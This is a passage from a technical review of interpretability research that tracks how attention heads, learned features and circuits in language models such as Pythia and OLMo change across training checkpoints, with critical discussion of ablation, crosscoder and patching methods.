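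Selectivity shows where a head attends, but not whether the model uses what the head copies. To test whether it does, Xu removed groups of heads by setting their outputs to zero and measured how often the model's top prediction was still the correct B. Removing heads together makes it harder for them to compensate for each other through self-repair. To account for the general damage that any ablation does, Xu compared each result with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

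| Heads removed | What the heads had become by the end | Change in accuracy at the end, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three former induction heads | Attention sinks | +0.3 |
| OLMoE: L10H2 | Attention sink | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: L6H1 | Duplicate-token head | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: L3H15, never an induction head | Duplicate-token head throughout | −3.2 |

An attention sink is a head that puts most of its attention on the first token, whatever the text. When the circuit formed, removing the three Pythia heads caused a 10.2-point drop, but once they became sinks, removing them had no more effect than removing random heads. L6H1 also lost its induction pattern, but it came to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token, and the model still depended on it. Tracking only induction selectivity would have made all these heads appear to have left the circuit.

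Xu explained the difference by treating duplicate detection as a step within induction, so that L6H1 changed roles within the circuit. In the standard account, however, an induction head depends on a previous-token head, and duplicate-token heads aren't involved. The ablations show that the duplicate-token heads matter for the task, but not how. Path patching from L6H1 or L3H15 to the remaining induction heads would show whether they provide input to those heads or affect the answer some other way. Xu didn't report the effect of removing L3H15 when the circuit first formed, so it is also unclear whether its role was new.

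The models' accuracy on synthetic sequences also casts doubt on the claim that the capability stays stable while the heads change. Removing the early heads at formation lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points in both Pythia and OLMoE, so accuracy must have been above 10% at that point. By the final checkpoints it had fallen by more than half, to 4–5%, and some of the heads may have lost their role because the models were doing less of this kind of induction. The low final accuracy also makes small differences hard to interpret, although the effects of L6H1 and L3H15 were each more than five standard deviations from those of the random controls.

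Xu acknowledged that the study covers a single run of each model and that induction heads turned into duplicate-token heads only in OLMoE. The contrast between the two outcomes therefore depends on a few heads, but it still shows that a head's disappearance from a pattern-based list can mean two different things.

### From induction to function vectors

The heads Xu followed either still did something related to repeated tokens or had stopped contributing. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, described a larger change, in which heads that once copied repeated text came to represent the task a prompt requires.

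In few-shot learning, the prompt demonstrates a task with several examples, such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", and the model continues the pattern. A function vector is an internal vector that represents the demonstrated task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) gives the example of an antonym vector, which can make a model produce antonyms when a researcher inserts it into a prompt with no antonym examples. Function-vector (FV) heads are the attention heads whose outputs make up this vector.

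Yin and Steinhardt identified them with a mediation score from earlier work:

1. For each task, average the head's output over prompts with correct examples. Call this average ā.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small". The prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, then run it again with the head's output replaced by ā.
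4. The score is the increase in the model's output for the correct answer.

In symbols, with p̃ for the shuffled prompt and y for the correct answer,

FV score = f(p̃ | head = ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

This is denoising with an averaged activation, so the score estimates how much of the examples' effect the head can restore on its own. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples in each prompt. Their induction score measures prefix matching and involves no intervention.

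Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. The scores were still related, since FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. When they ablated induction heads but spared the top FV heads, few-shot accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell about as much as when they ablated random heads. Ablating FV heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced accuracy much more.

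Yin and Steinhardt then examined eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many heads with high FV scores at the end had started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then declined as their FV scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared and, unlike accuracy on agreement, kept improving throughout. These heads therefore changed while the behaviour was still developing.

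Yin and Steinhardt offered two conjectures. In the first, induction heads are an early version of FV heads, and a head stops using the simpler mechanism once the better one works. In the second, the head performs both functions, and its induction score falls only because its attention is now divided between them. They favoured the first, partly because ablating FV heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot, which would be unexpected if FV heads depended on combining the two functions. But they acknowledged that the first conjecture doesn't explain why some FV heads never had a high induction score.

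The absence of heads that changed from FV to induction is weaker evidence than it seems. FV scores only began to rise at around step 16,000, long after induction heads had formed, so heads had little opportunity to make that change. Yin and Steinhardt also chose the heads with the highest final scores and looked back at their histories, so they would have missed induction heads that ended up as something else, such as the sinks in Xu's study.

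### What would show that a head had converted

"Induction heads become FV heads" can mean that particular heads switched from induction to computing function vectors (FVs), or that induction helped the model learn to compute them, and these two claims need different evidence.

To show that a head switched from induction to acting as a function vector (FV) head, researchers would have to measure its causal effect on both tasks at each checkpoint. They could ablate it on repeated random text to measure its effect on copying, and on few-shot prompts to measure its effect on few-shot performance. If the first effect disappears as the second grows, the head has converted. If both remain, it performs both functions, as in the second conjecture. A falling attention score can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would also need to compare how often early induction heads become FV heads with how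 often other heads in the same layers do. Any head that forms early in the middle of the network might be more likely to take on a later role, whether or not it once did induction.

Showing that induction helped FV heads develop requires changing the training run. Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, called the existing evidence correlational and trained models with much less incentive to copy. FV heads still developed and remained causally important. FV heads therefore probably don't require strong induction, but individual heads could still change function during ordinary training.

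The order in which the two kinds of head appear seems fairly robust. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, also found that FV heads emerged after induction heads, in models with up to 3 billion parameters. The order alone does not settle whether either claim is true.

### Same heads, same neurons or same algorithm

Whether a circuit has stayed the same depends on what has to match between two checkpoints.

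| What has to match | What researchers compare | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The smallest set with a given causal effect | Mostly retained as the set shrinks in Pythia-1B, but completely replaced in one run of Pythia-410M |
| Heads | Which heads pass a test at each checkpoint | Often replaced, for both agreement and induction |
| Connections | Which heads the neurons work through | Rerouted from L15H7 to L13H7 in Pythia-1B |
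| Role of a given head | What the head attends to or contributes | Can change while the head stays in use |
| Algorithm | The steps, and the information each one uses | Roughly stable on the name task, at the level of head types |

A circuit can match its earlier version at one level but not at another. In Pythia-1B, most of the neurons stayed while the head that served them changed. In OLMoE, L6H1 stayed useful for induction but took on a different role. FV heads may be the same as before only in their position in the network, since both their attention and their effect on the output have changed.

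A head's position isn't always enough to track it through training. Kapl and colleagues studied models that start with four layers and grow by copying layers, after which the copies train separately. The twelve strongest induction heads in the finished 3-billion-parameter model descended from four heads in the original layers, and ten of the twelve came from only two of those heads. One of those two, L2H10, was no longer among the strongest twelve, but three of its copies were, so tracking only its original position would miss them.

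Claims about the algorithm are the hardest to test, because they depend on how finely a researcher describes it. Yao and colleagues described agreement as storing the subject's number, carrying it to the verb's position and choosing the matching form. Almost any mechanism that solves the task would fit this description, so a match between training steps 2,000 and 143,000 would be weak evidence that the algorithm had stayed the same. A more informative test would look for a detail of the final circuit, in which neurons detect plural subjects and singular seems to be the default. Yao and colleagues reported this only for the final checkpoint. The model's early preference for singular verbs suggests that the default could date from before it learned agreement. Repeating the neuron measurements at step 2,000 would show whether the first working circuit already used this default.

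Xu's screen for induction heads admits only heads with the standard induction pattern, so every circuit it finds will appear to use the same algorithm. Xu found the duplicate-token heads only by also ablating heads that had failed the screen. To detect a new algorithm, researchers would have to search each checkpoint for any component with a causal effect on the task, and work out what it does before comparing it with known components.

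## Following facts and learned features across checkpoints

Tracking heads or neurons through training works best if each has a single function that doesn't change. In OLMoE, the head L6H1 stayed in use but its function changed. Neurons are hard to track for a different reason: a model may represent more concepts than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does this by representing each concept as a direction in activation space, usually spread over many neurons. One neuron then responds to several unrelated concepts, and a concept can persist while the neurons that represent it change.

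Neurons are sometimes a suitable unit for describing circuits. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B needed only 18 neurons and one attention head, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* makes the claim about language models in general. But a concept that lines up with a few neurons at the end of training may not have done so earlier, so some researchers instead learn features from the activations.

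### One dictionary for several checkpoints

The usual tool for following learned features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate SAE for each of seven Pythia checkpoints, matches features across checkpoints and tests them by ablation. *Learning to Read Out* points out that even SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn partly different features, which makes the matching error-prone. If a feature has no match at a later checkpoint, the model may have lost it, or the later SAE may just not have learned it.

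A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint c and records the activation x_c at each token. The crosscoder then computes

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c · x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c · f + b_c

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, E_c and D_c are learned matrices for checkpoint c, and b and b_c are learned constants. The list f is shared, so feature i has a single activation fᵢ on each token. But it has a separate direction at each checkpoint, dᵢ_c, which is column i of D_c. Training minimises

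loss = Σ_c |x_c − x̂_c|² + λ · Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ · |dᵢ_c|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises explanations with many active features. Suppose fᵢ is 2 on some token and the feature's directions at three checkpoints have lengths 0, 0.5 and 1 (invented numbers). The feature then adds vectors of length 0, 1 and 2 to the three reconstructions, and 3λ to the loss. If the first checkpoint doesn't represent the concept, a longer direction there would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training keeps it near zero. The length of a feature's direction can therefore measure how strongly each checkpoint represents the concept.

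In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used this measure on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed before training and slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, although 20 of the 32 checkpoints came from the first 10,000 steps. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads appear in Pythia around step 1,000, so a type of head and the features named after it can form at quite different times.

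Ge and colleagues also found that most features' directions turned by nearly 90 degrees at around step 1,000. Calling a feature the "same" across checkpoints therefore means that it is active on the same tokens. The crosscoder guarantees this by giving each feature one activation for all checkpoints, but the model may store the information in a different direction, which later layers would need different weights to read.

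For subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the phrase "near the desk". Three features each had the largest estimated effect on the answer at different points in training, so features show the same kind of turnover as heads. Removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the behaviour at checkpoints throughout training.

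### Which features matter, and when

If a feature has a long direction at a checkpoint, the checkpoint represents that concept but may not use it for a particular task. To measure how much a model uses each feature, *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) estimates the feature's indirect effect on subject–verb agreement. The paper studies models of about 1 billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and multilingual BLOOM families.

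They chose checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and for changes in the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, so they used checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000). The OLMo checkpoints ranged from 2 billion to 3 trillion tokens, and the BLOOM checkpoints from 550 million to 341 billion. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and covered two or three checkpoints.

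For a prompt x, let m(x) = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb). The indirect effect of a feature is

IE = m(x with the feature set to zero) − m(x)

and is positive if the feature helps the model choose the right verb. Zero is a more natural replacement here than it is for a head, since a sparse feature is inactive on most tokens anyway. Bayazit and colleagues did not ablate every feature. They estimated the effects from gradients averaged over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value, much as EAP-IG does for edges. They then compared checkpoints using the Relative Indirect Effect:

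RelIE at checkpoint c = |IE at c| / (sum of |IE| over all the checkpoints)

Feature 4897 in one of the Pythia crosscoders detects words ending in "-ists". Its RelIE is 0.45 at 1 billion tokens, 0.41 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 286 billion. These are shares of a total, which could have come from effects of 0.90, 0.82 and 0.28:

0.90/2.00 = 0.45, 0.82/2.00 = 0.41, 0.28/2.00 = 0.14

RelIE discards the sign and absolute size of the effects, so it can show when a feature mattered most but not whether it helped or how much. Effects a hundred times smaller would give the same shares, and so would 0.90, 0.82 and −0.28, although the feature would then have ended up favouring the wrong verb. Bayazit and colleagues reduced the problem of size by examining only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. They also set average effects below 0.1 to zero, which could make a feature with effects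 of 0.09 and 0.11 look specific to one checkpoint.

The two-checkpoint crosscoders add detail to this feature's history. In the crosscoder for 128 million and 1 billion tokens, an "-ists" feature has a RelIE of 0.91 at the later checkpoint, so its effect there is about ten times as large as at the earlier one. In the crosscoder for 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, the later checkpoint's share is 0.37, whereas the three-checkpoint figures imply 0.41/0.86, or 0.48. The feature becomes important early and later fades in both analyses, but the exact shares depend on the crosscoder. Comparing crosscoders also brings back the matching problem, since only the description "-ists" links these features.

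Many early features in Pythia detected particular words or word endings, such as "man", "woman" and "-ans". Later features detected broader classes, including plural nouns for people, prepositions and nouns formed from verbs. Many important features were specific to the checkpoint at either 4 billion or 286 billion training tokens, although accuracy hardly changed between the two. In BLOOM, features for single languages gave way to features shared across languages, mainly those written in the Latin alphabet. Bayazit and colleagues wrote the feature descriptions themselves, without seeing the RelIE values, and could not interpret some of the features.

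### How far to trust the feature estimates

To check RelIE against real interventions, they ablated the ten most important features for each of four types of agreement, one feature at a time. They then ranked the features by how much more the ablation changed the later checkpoint's answers than the earlier one's. This ratio's rank correlation with RelIE averaged 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. A score computed from the lengths of the directions correlated less strongly with the ratio, at 0.787 and 0.843, although it did slightly better than RelIE for OLMo between 4 billion and 33 billion tokens.

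This is good evidence that the gradient estimates order the leading features correctly. It doesn't test whether the sizes of the estimates are accurate, and it can't reveal important features that the estimates missed, because it covers only features selected using those estimates.

The crosscoder also leaves out part of each activation. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. If the loss is in nats, a rise of 0.54 means that the geometric mean probability of the right token fell to about 58% of its previous value. The crosscoder therefore leaves out the most at the checkpoint where the model is most capable.

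Like any patching score, a feature's effect also depends on the rest of the model. *Learning to Read Out* finds that Pythia's unembedding matrix reorganises between about steps 512 and 1,600. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher probability than "are", but decoding the same internal state with the final model's unembedding matrix reverses the order. Bayazit and colleagues' checkpoints at steps 512 and 2,000 lie on either side of this change, so a feature's effect could have grown between them even if the feature stayed the same.

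### Tracing facts without intervening

A model has to learn facts individually, unlike agreement, which follows a general rule. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the components that OLMo-7B uses to recall 160 facts, such as Canada's capital or the director of *The Godfather*. They used 40 checkpoints between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens of training, plus the final model at 2,731 billion. Patching a model of this size at so many checkpoints would have taken too much computation, so they used information flow routes instead.

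Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, developed this method to trace a prediction from a single forward pass. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each point where the model adds vectors together, the method scores each vector z by how close it is to the sum y:

proximity = max(|y| − |z − y|, 0)

Here |·| is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Each vector's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the vectors, and the method follows only vectors whose importance is above a threshold. If y = (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), the proximities are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 − 3 = 1, so the importances are 0.75 and 0.25.

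Ferrando and Voita found information flow routes for a batch of 50 name-task prompts in 5 seconds, while the published time for ACDC was 8 minutes. They also didn't need corrupted prompts. They regarded patching's reliance on these as a weakness because the choice of prompt affects the result. The routes consisted largely of heads from the known name circuit, but they also included several heads that were active on almost every prompt. These heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for sentences with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses both methods, likewise reports that information flow routes tend to find larger circuits and more generic components than path patching.

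The method is faster but gives weaker causal evidence. In the example above, if later layers read only the second entry of y, the vector with an importance of 0.25 determines the answer and the other has no effect. A vector that points against the sum, such as (−1, 0), scores zero even if removing it would change the prediction. *MIB* therefore classes the method as "non-causal". The method shows which components contributed most to the residual stream as the model made a prediction, but not what the model would have predicted without them. Hakimi and colleagues saw one advantage in this, since a method that removes nothing can't trigger self-repair.

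### Heads that come and go in factual recall

Hakimi and colleagues sorted heads by how widely they appeared in the routes. General heads appeared for more than 10% of tokens on average. Entity heads passed that threshold only for the subject and the answer, relation-answer heads only for the answers to one type of question, such as questions about capitals, and answer-specific heads only for individual facts.

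| | 20 billion tokens | End of the period studied |
|---|---|---|
| General heads | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer heads | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific heads | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, out of 1,024 | 113 | 423 |

Hakimi and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the final model and found the highest turnover among answer-specific heads. Even at the last checkpoint before the final model, the set of answer-specific heads had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2 with the final set. But that checkpoint comes at 838 billion tokens, with more than two thirds of training remaining. Over the shorter gaps between successive checkpoints, answer-specific heads kept their role 48% of the time, compared with 95% for general heads. The few entity heads were about as unstable as the answer-specific heads, keeping their role 45% of the time.

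Some of this turnover follows from the definitions. Each relation has 12 to 20 facts. If the answers are single tokens, a head that contributes to one fact counts as answer-specific, but a head that contributes to two or three facts passes the 10% threshold and becomes a relation-answer head. A small change in a score can therefore move a head into another category. Hakimi and colleagues found that reasonable changes to the threshold didn't alter the overall trends, but they didn't ablate the heads to test whether a head's effect on the model's output changed when its category did.

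MLP blocks looked much more stable, and most counted as general throughout. The researchers cautioned that this may be because each block combines many neurons and because they used a much higher threshold (90%) for blocks.

OLMo learned facts about places before facts about names. Its accuracy reached 80% after 104 billion tokens for the group of mostly place-based facts, which also included languages and sports, and after 293 billion for facts about authors, directors and chief executives. Hakimi and colleagues attributed the delay to the greater difficulty of picking the right person from many candidates. Frequency is at least as plausible an explanation, because they counted about 92,000 occurrences each for the subjects and answers in the first group in a text corpus, compared with about 2,000 for the second. They chose only facts that the final model answered confidently, so they couldn't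 observe facts that the model learned and then forgot.

### New facts in models that are already trained

OLMo's training data probably contained these facts many times in many forms, which makes it hard to say when learning began. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) controlled exposure to facts by continuing to train GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, city, university, field of study and employer, and appeared between 1 and 27 times.

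At successive checkpoints, Ou and colleagues ranked the edges with EAP-IG and kept a fixed number, from 8,000 in GPT-2 small to 50,000 in the two largest models. They chose these numbers so that the circuit retained more than 70% of the model's performance. Eight thousand is about a quarter of the edges in GPT-2 small, five times the maximum share that Tigges and colleagues allowed, so these circuits are much less selective.

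To see whether a few edges came to dominate, Ou and colleagues divided each edge's absolute score by the total to get a share P and computed the entropy, −Σ P · log P. Four edges with equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, which falls to 0.94 if one has 70% and the others 10% each. The entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly, with the turning point at epoch 7 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 medium and epoch 1 in the others (an epoch is one pass through the training data). After that point, the circuits also approached the final circuit more slowly. They called the two periods formation and optimisation.

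They then tested whether the choice of edges mattered. They took the sets of edges from four checkpoints of GPT-2 small (the first, the last, and those just before and just after the turning point) and used each set as the circuit at every checkpoint. They scored the circuits by how often the answer's first token was among the ten most probable. All four sets improved only after formation, but the two later sets ended up 54% better on average than the two earlier ones.

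Because all four sets improved, training must have changed what the components compute as well as which edges matter. The 54% advantage shows that the later edges suit the later weights better. It is weaker evidence for a sharp shift at the turning point, since gradual change would also make the last set fit better than the first. Comparing the sets from just before and just after the turning point would test for a sharp shift more directly.

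Ou and colleagues also described a deep-to-shallow order, in which the middle and later layers first learn to extract a fact and the lower layers then build richer representations of the subject. The first step has direct support, because heads that move information to the end of the prompt became more common in the middle and later layers as the circuit formed. They inferred the second step mainly because performance kept rising after the circuit's structure had settled.

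### Features, components and edges

The three kinds of unit differ in how researchers recognise them at another checkpoint, and this limits what each can establish.

| Unit | What makes it the same unit later | What tracking it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | It is active on the same tokens | When a concept starts or stops affecting the answer | Which heads and neurons compute it, and anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct |
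| Component | It has the same position in the network | Which parts the model depends on, if researchers ablate or patch them | A concept that moves to other parts |
| Edge | It joins the same two components | Whether one checkpoint's connections are enough at another | A change in the information that passes along it |

The type of intervention matters as much as the unit studied. Bayazit and colleagues' ablations support a causal claim about a few features, while Hakimi and colleagues' much larger survey of heads shows only where the model was active. Ablating just the heads that changed category, at two or three of the 40 checkpoints, would have taken far less compute than patching at all 40.

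As with induction and FV heads, the order in which features appear doesn't show whether one helped another form. Between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens, Pythia's "-ists" feature lost most of its effect, while a feature for plural nouns that denote people, such as "students" and "bloggers", gained one. The model may have built the general feature from specific ones like "-ists" or learned it independently. The RelIE values would be the same in either case.

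## Moving activations and weights between checkpoints

Most studies of circuits during training measure each checkpoint separately and compare the results. They can show that a head became important between two checkpoints, but not how much of the change in behaviour came from that head, because the rest of the model changed too. Cross-checkpoint patching tests a component's contribution directly. Researchers copy an activation or a component's weights from one checkpoint (the donor) into another (the host) and check whether the host then behaves like the donor.

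### Grafts and transplants

Dahiya and Blondin distinguish two versions. In an activation graft, both checkpoints run on the same prompt, and the researcher overwrites a component's output in the host with its output in the donor. In a parameter transplant, the researcher copies the component's weights instead. The host then runs normally, so the component computes a new output from the host's own activations. The recovery score from activation patching applies to both, with checkpoints in place of prompts:

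recovery = (modified host − host) / (donor − host)

Moving activations and moving weights can give opposite results for the same component. Suppose an early component multiplies its input by a and a later head multiplies the result by b, so that an input of 1 gives an output of a × b. Training raises a from 1 to 3 and leaves b at 1, so the earlier checkpoint (the host) outputs 1 and the later one (the donor) outputs 3. Copying the head's output from the donor into the host raises the host's output to 3, which is full recovery, although training never changed the head. Copying the head's weights has no effect, while copying the early component's weights gives full recovery.

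A graft therefore locates a point that the effects of training pass through, and a transplant locates weights that produce those effects. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a transplant method because of this difference.

### Whether two checkpoints encode information alike

Both methods assume that the host can use the donor's activations or weights. A vector that means "plural" in one model could mean something else, or nothing, in another. Researchers who join independently trained networks usually train an extra layer to translate between them. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) found that such a layer could join typical networks with the same architecture and data distribution, even when their random seeds and training samples differed.

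Cross-checkpoint studies normally use no translation layer, because one checkpoint developed from the other. This is reasonable late in training but riskier near the start. Ge and colleagues tracked feature directions in Pythia and found that they turned sharply at around step 1,000, so an activation from the end of training might be of little use to a model at that step. A failed transplant is therefore ambiguous, since the component may lack the ability in question or the host model may be unable to use it. A successful transplant is easier to interpret, because mismatched checkpoints are unlikely to produce the right behaviour by chance.

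When a patch changes the input as well as the checkpoint, a control that keeps the input the same can measure the disruption caused by switching checkpoints. For example, a researcher might test whether the host can use the donor's representation of a carried digit in addition. The score is the log probability of the digit that would be correct with the opposite carry, minus that of the correct digit. Suppose the score is −4 in the unmodified host, −2.5 after inserting the donor's activations from the same problem, and −0.5 after inserting the donor's activations from a problem with the opposite carry. Switching checkpoints accounts for 1.5 of the total change of 3.5, so only 2 can be due to the carry.

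Same-input transfer can't serve as a control when researchers are studying what changed between the checkpoints, because it is then the experiment itself. They can instead transfer a different component of similar size from the donor, to check that donor components don't help in general.

### When Pythia prefers the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin used both methods to study a temporary failure on the name task. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name, so they rank "John" above "Mary" for the sentence about the drink. Their accuracy, measured as how often they choose the right name over the repeated one, is lowest at step 2,000 in the 160-million and 410-million models (32% and 29%) and at step 1,000 in the 1-billion model (36%). Dahiya and Blondin call this low point the floor. Accuracy later rises to nearly 100%.

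The models did not get worse at predicting text in general. The 160-million-parameter model's loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also occurred in all nine PolyPythias runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested, and it persisted with new names and sentence templates. However, it reflects a relative preference between the two names. At the dip's lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and its top prediction was neither name on about 99% of prompts.

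To find where the preference came from, they patched the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name, in layers 3 to 5 of the 160-million-parameter model. They replaced it with activations from a matched prompt that had a different name in that position. Both prompts were run on the same checkpoint, and they repeated the patches on other checkpoints to compare them.

| Logit difference, 160-million model | Floor | End of training |
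|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| Matched activation at the second mention | +0.200 | −0.333 |
| Random vector of the same length | +0.167 | −0.336 |

Early in training, the patch turned a preference for the wrong name into a slight preference for the right one, and at the end of training it did the reverse. The random vectors had almost exactly the same effect as the matched activations, so the effect comes from removing the original state, not from bringing in another name. When random vectors replaced the activations at the first mention of the repeated name, at the other name, or at a nearby word, the sign of the effect stayed the same throughout training.

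Replacing the whole state can't show which information in it was harmful. Dahiya and Blondin tested one candidate, a direction that a linear classifier could use to tell whether the name was a repeat. Removing that direction at the floor lowered accuracy further, from 32% to as low as 23%. They also tested whether the model gave a name an extra boost when both mentions matched. Two mentions raised the name's logit by less than the sum of their separate effects, so a matching bonus doesn't explain the preference.

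### The heads that copy the wrong name

The better explanation is that some attention heads copy names before the model has learned which name to avoid. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads whose replacement improved the floor model's answers, then tested this fixed selection on new prompts. In the 160-million-parameter model, they selected 21 of 144 heads. They replaced each selected head's output at the end of the sentence with its average over prompts without a repeated name. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160-million model, 0.29 in the 410-million model and 0.38 in the 1-billion model.

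They used averages to avoid bringing in another prompt's name. To check whether any similar heads would work as well, they built 200 comparison sets from the same layers, matched on where the heads attend and how strongly they write. On the prompts for this comparison, the selected heads had an effect of 1.09, and no comparison set exceeded 0.06. The evidence is weaker in a 160-million-parameter model they trained separately, where the corresponding figures were 0.319 and 0.316.

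Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the heads copy a specific name. They kept the sentence unchanged but replaced the heads' value vectors at the first mention with those of a different name. In the official 160-million-parameter model, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's rose by 2.3, as expected if the heads copy whichever name is there.

One of the 21 heads is L4H6, which Tigges and colleagues saw become a name mover at around step 2,000. At that point its copying evidently works against the right answer, so a copying score can identify what a head does without indicating whether it helps with the task.

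### Giving an early model a mature head

Each finished model has a head that lowers the repeated name's logit. Dahiya and Blondin identified it as the head whose replacement hurt performance most, then followed it back through training. In the 160-million-parameter model, this head is L8H9. At the end of training, it directs 93% of its attention from the final word to the second mention of the repeated name. The figure was 0.9% at the floor, but 85% only a thousand steps later.

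They transplanted this head's final query, key, value and output weights into the same head at the floor checkpoint to test whether what it had learned could fix the early model.

| Model | Logit difference at the floor | After the transplant | End of training | Recovery | Accuracy after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | 69% |
| 410 million | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 89% |
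| 1 billion | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 81% |

Transplanting one head's weights was enough to reverse the average preference in all three models, even the 1-billion model, where the host comes from step 1,000, when the model's internal directions were still changing rapidly. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads recovered only −5% to 11%, so mature weights don't help in general. In the 410-million model, adding the eight heads that most strongly promote the right name increased recovery to 88.1%.

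The transplant worked because it changed where the head attends and what it writes, not just the strength of its output. In the 160-million-parameter model, multiplying the early head's output by 16 left accuracy at 36%, still below chance.

Grafting the mature head's output also raised the logit difference, by 0.58 in the 160-million-parameter model and 0.75 in the 410-million-parameter model, while grafting a control head's output of similar size changed it by 0.01 and −0.35. Transplanting the mature head had raised it more, by 1.60 and 2.58. Dahiya and Blondin treated the two methods as ways to answer different questions and did not explain the gap. One possible reason is that the grafted output was computed from activations that the early model doesn't have, whereas a transplanted head computes its output from the early model's own activations.

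### How this fits with a stable algorithm

These results are consistent with the finding that the name algorithm is roughly stable in Pythia, because Tigges and colleagues measured stability only after the circuit had formed. The failure comes earlier, between steps 2,000 and 3,000, when the 160-million-parameter model goes from copying names with almost no suppression to both copying and suppressing them. Both mechanisms are in place when the stable period begins.

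The roles of individual heads kept changing after the recovery. Dahiya and Blondin had seen a large benefit from replacing the 21 copying heads at the floor, but at later checkpoints the benefit was smaller and inconsistent. Using a different replacement, they found that these heads eventually helped the official 160-million model. Copying is useful once other heads direct it to the right name or suppress the wrong one.

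The order seems to hold beyond Pythia. In two GPT-2 models trained by a Stanford group, information about the repetition was already harmful at step 1,500, when replacing the head that later became the suppressing head (a different one in each run) had almost no effect. In OLMo, patching the second mention also changed from helpful to harmful, but the early effect was only 0.04. Subject–verb agreement showed no such reversal, so not every circuit goes through a stage in which its inputs are harmful.

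### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning offers an easier setting for these experiments, because the model being patched is already competent and its weights usually change less. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching to find out why training on arithmetic makes a model better at entity tracking. In this task, a prompt places seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q …") and ends with "Box F contains the".

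On an entity-tracking task, Llama-7B got 66% right. Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on conversations, got 67%, and Goat and FLoat, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, both got 82%. Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama, then tested the same heads in the other models by replacing the outputs of all the rest with averages. The circuit alone scored 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat, more than the full Llama model, while random circuits of the same size scored about 1% or less. When they searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72.

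The circuit works mainly by position. One group of heads detects where the queried box appears in the list, another passes that position to the end of the prompt, and a third, the value fetchers, uses the position to attend to the right object and retrieve it. Prakash and colleagues ran Llama and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied one group's outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama. Copying only the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised it substantially.

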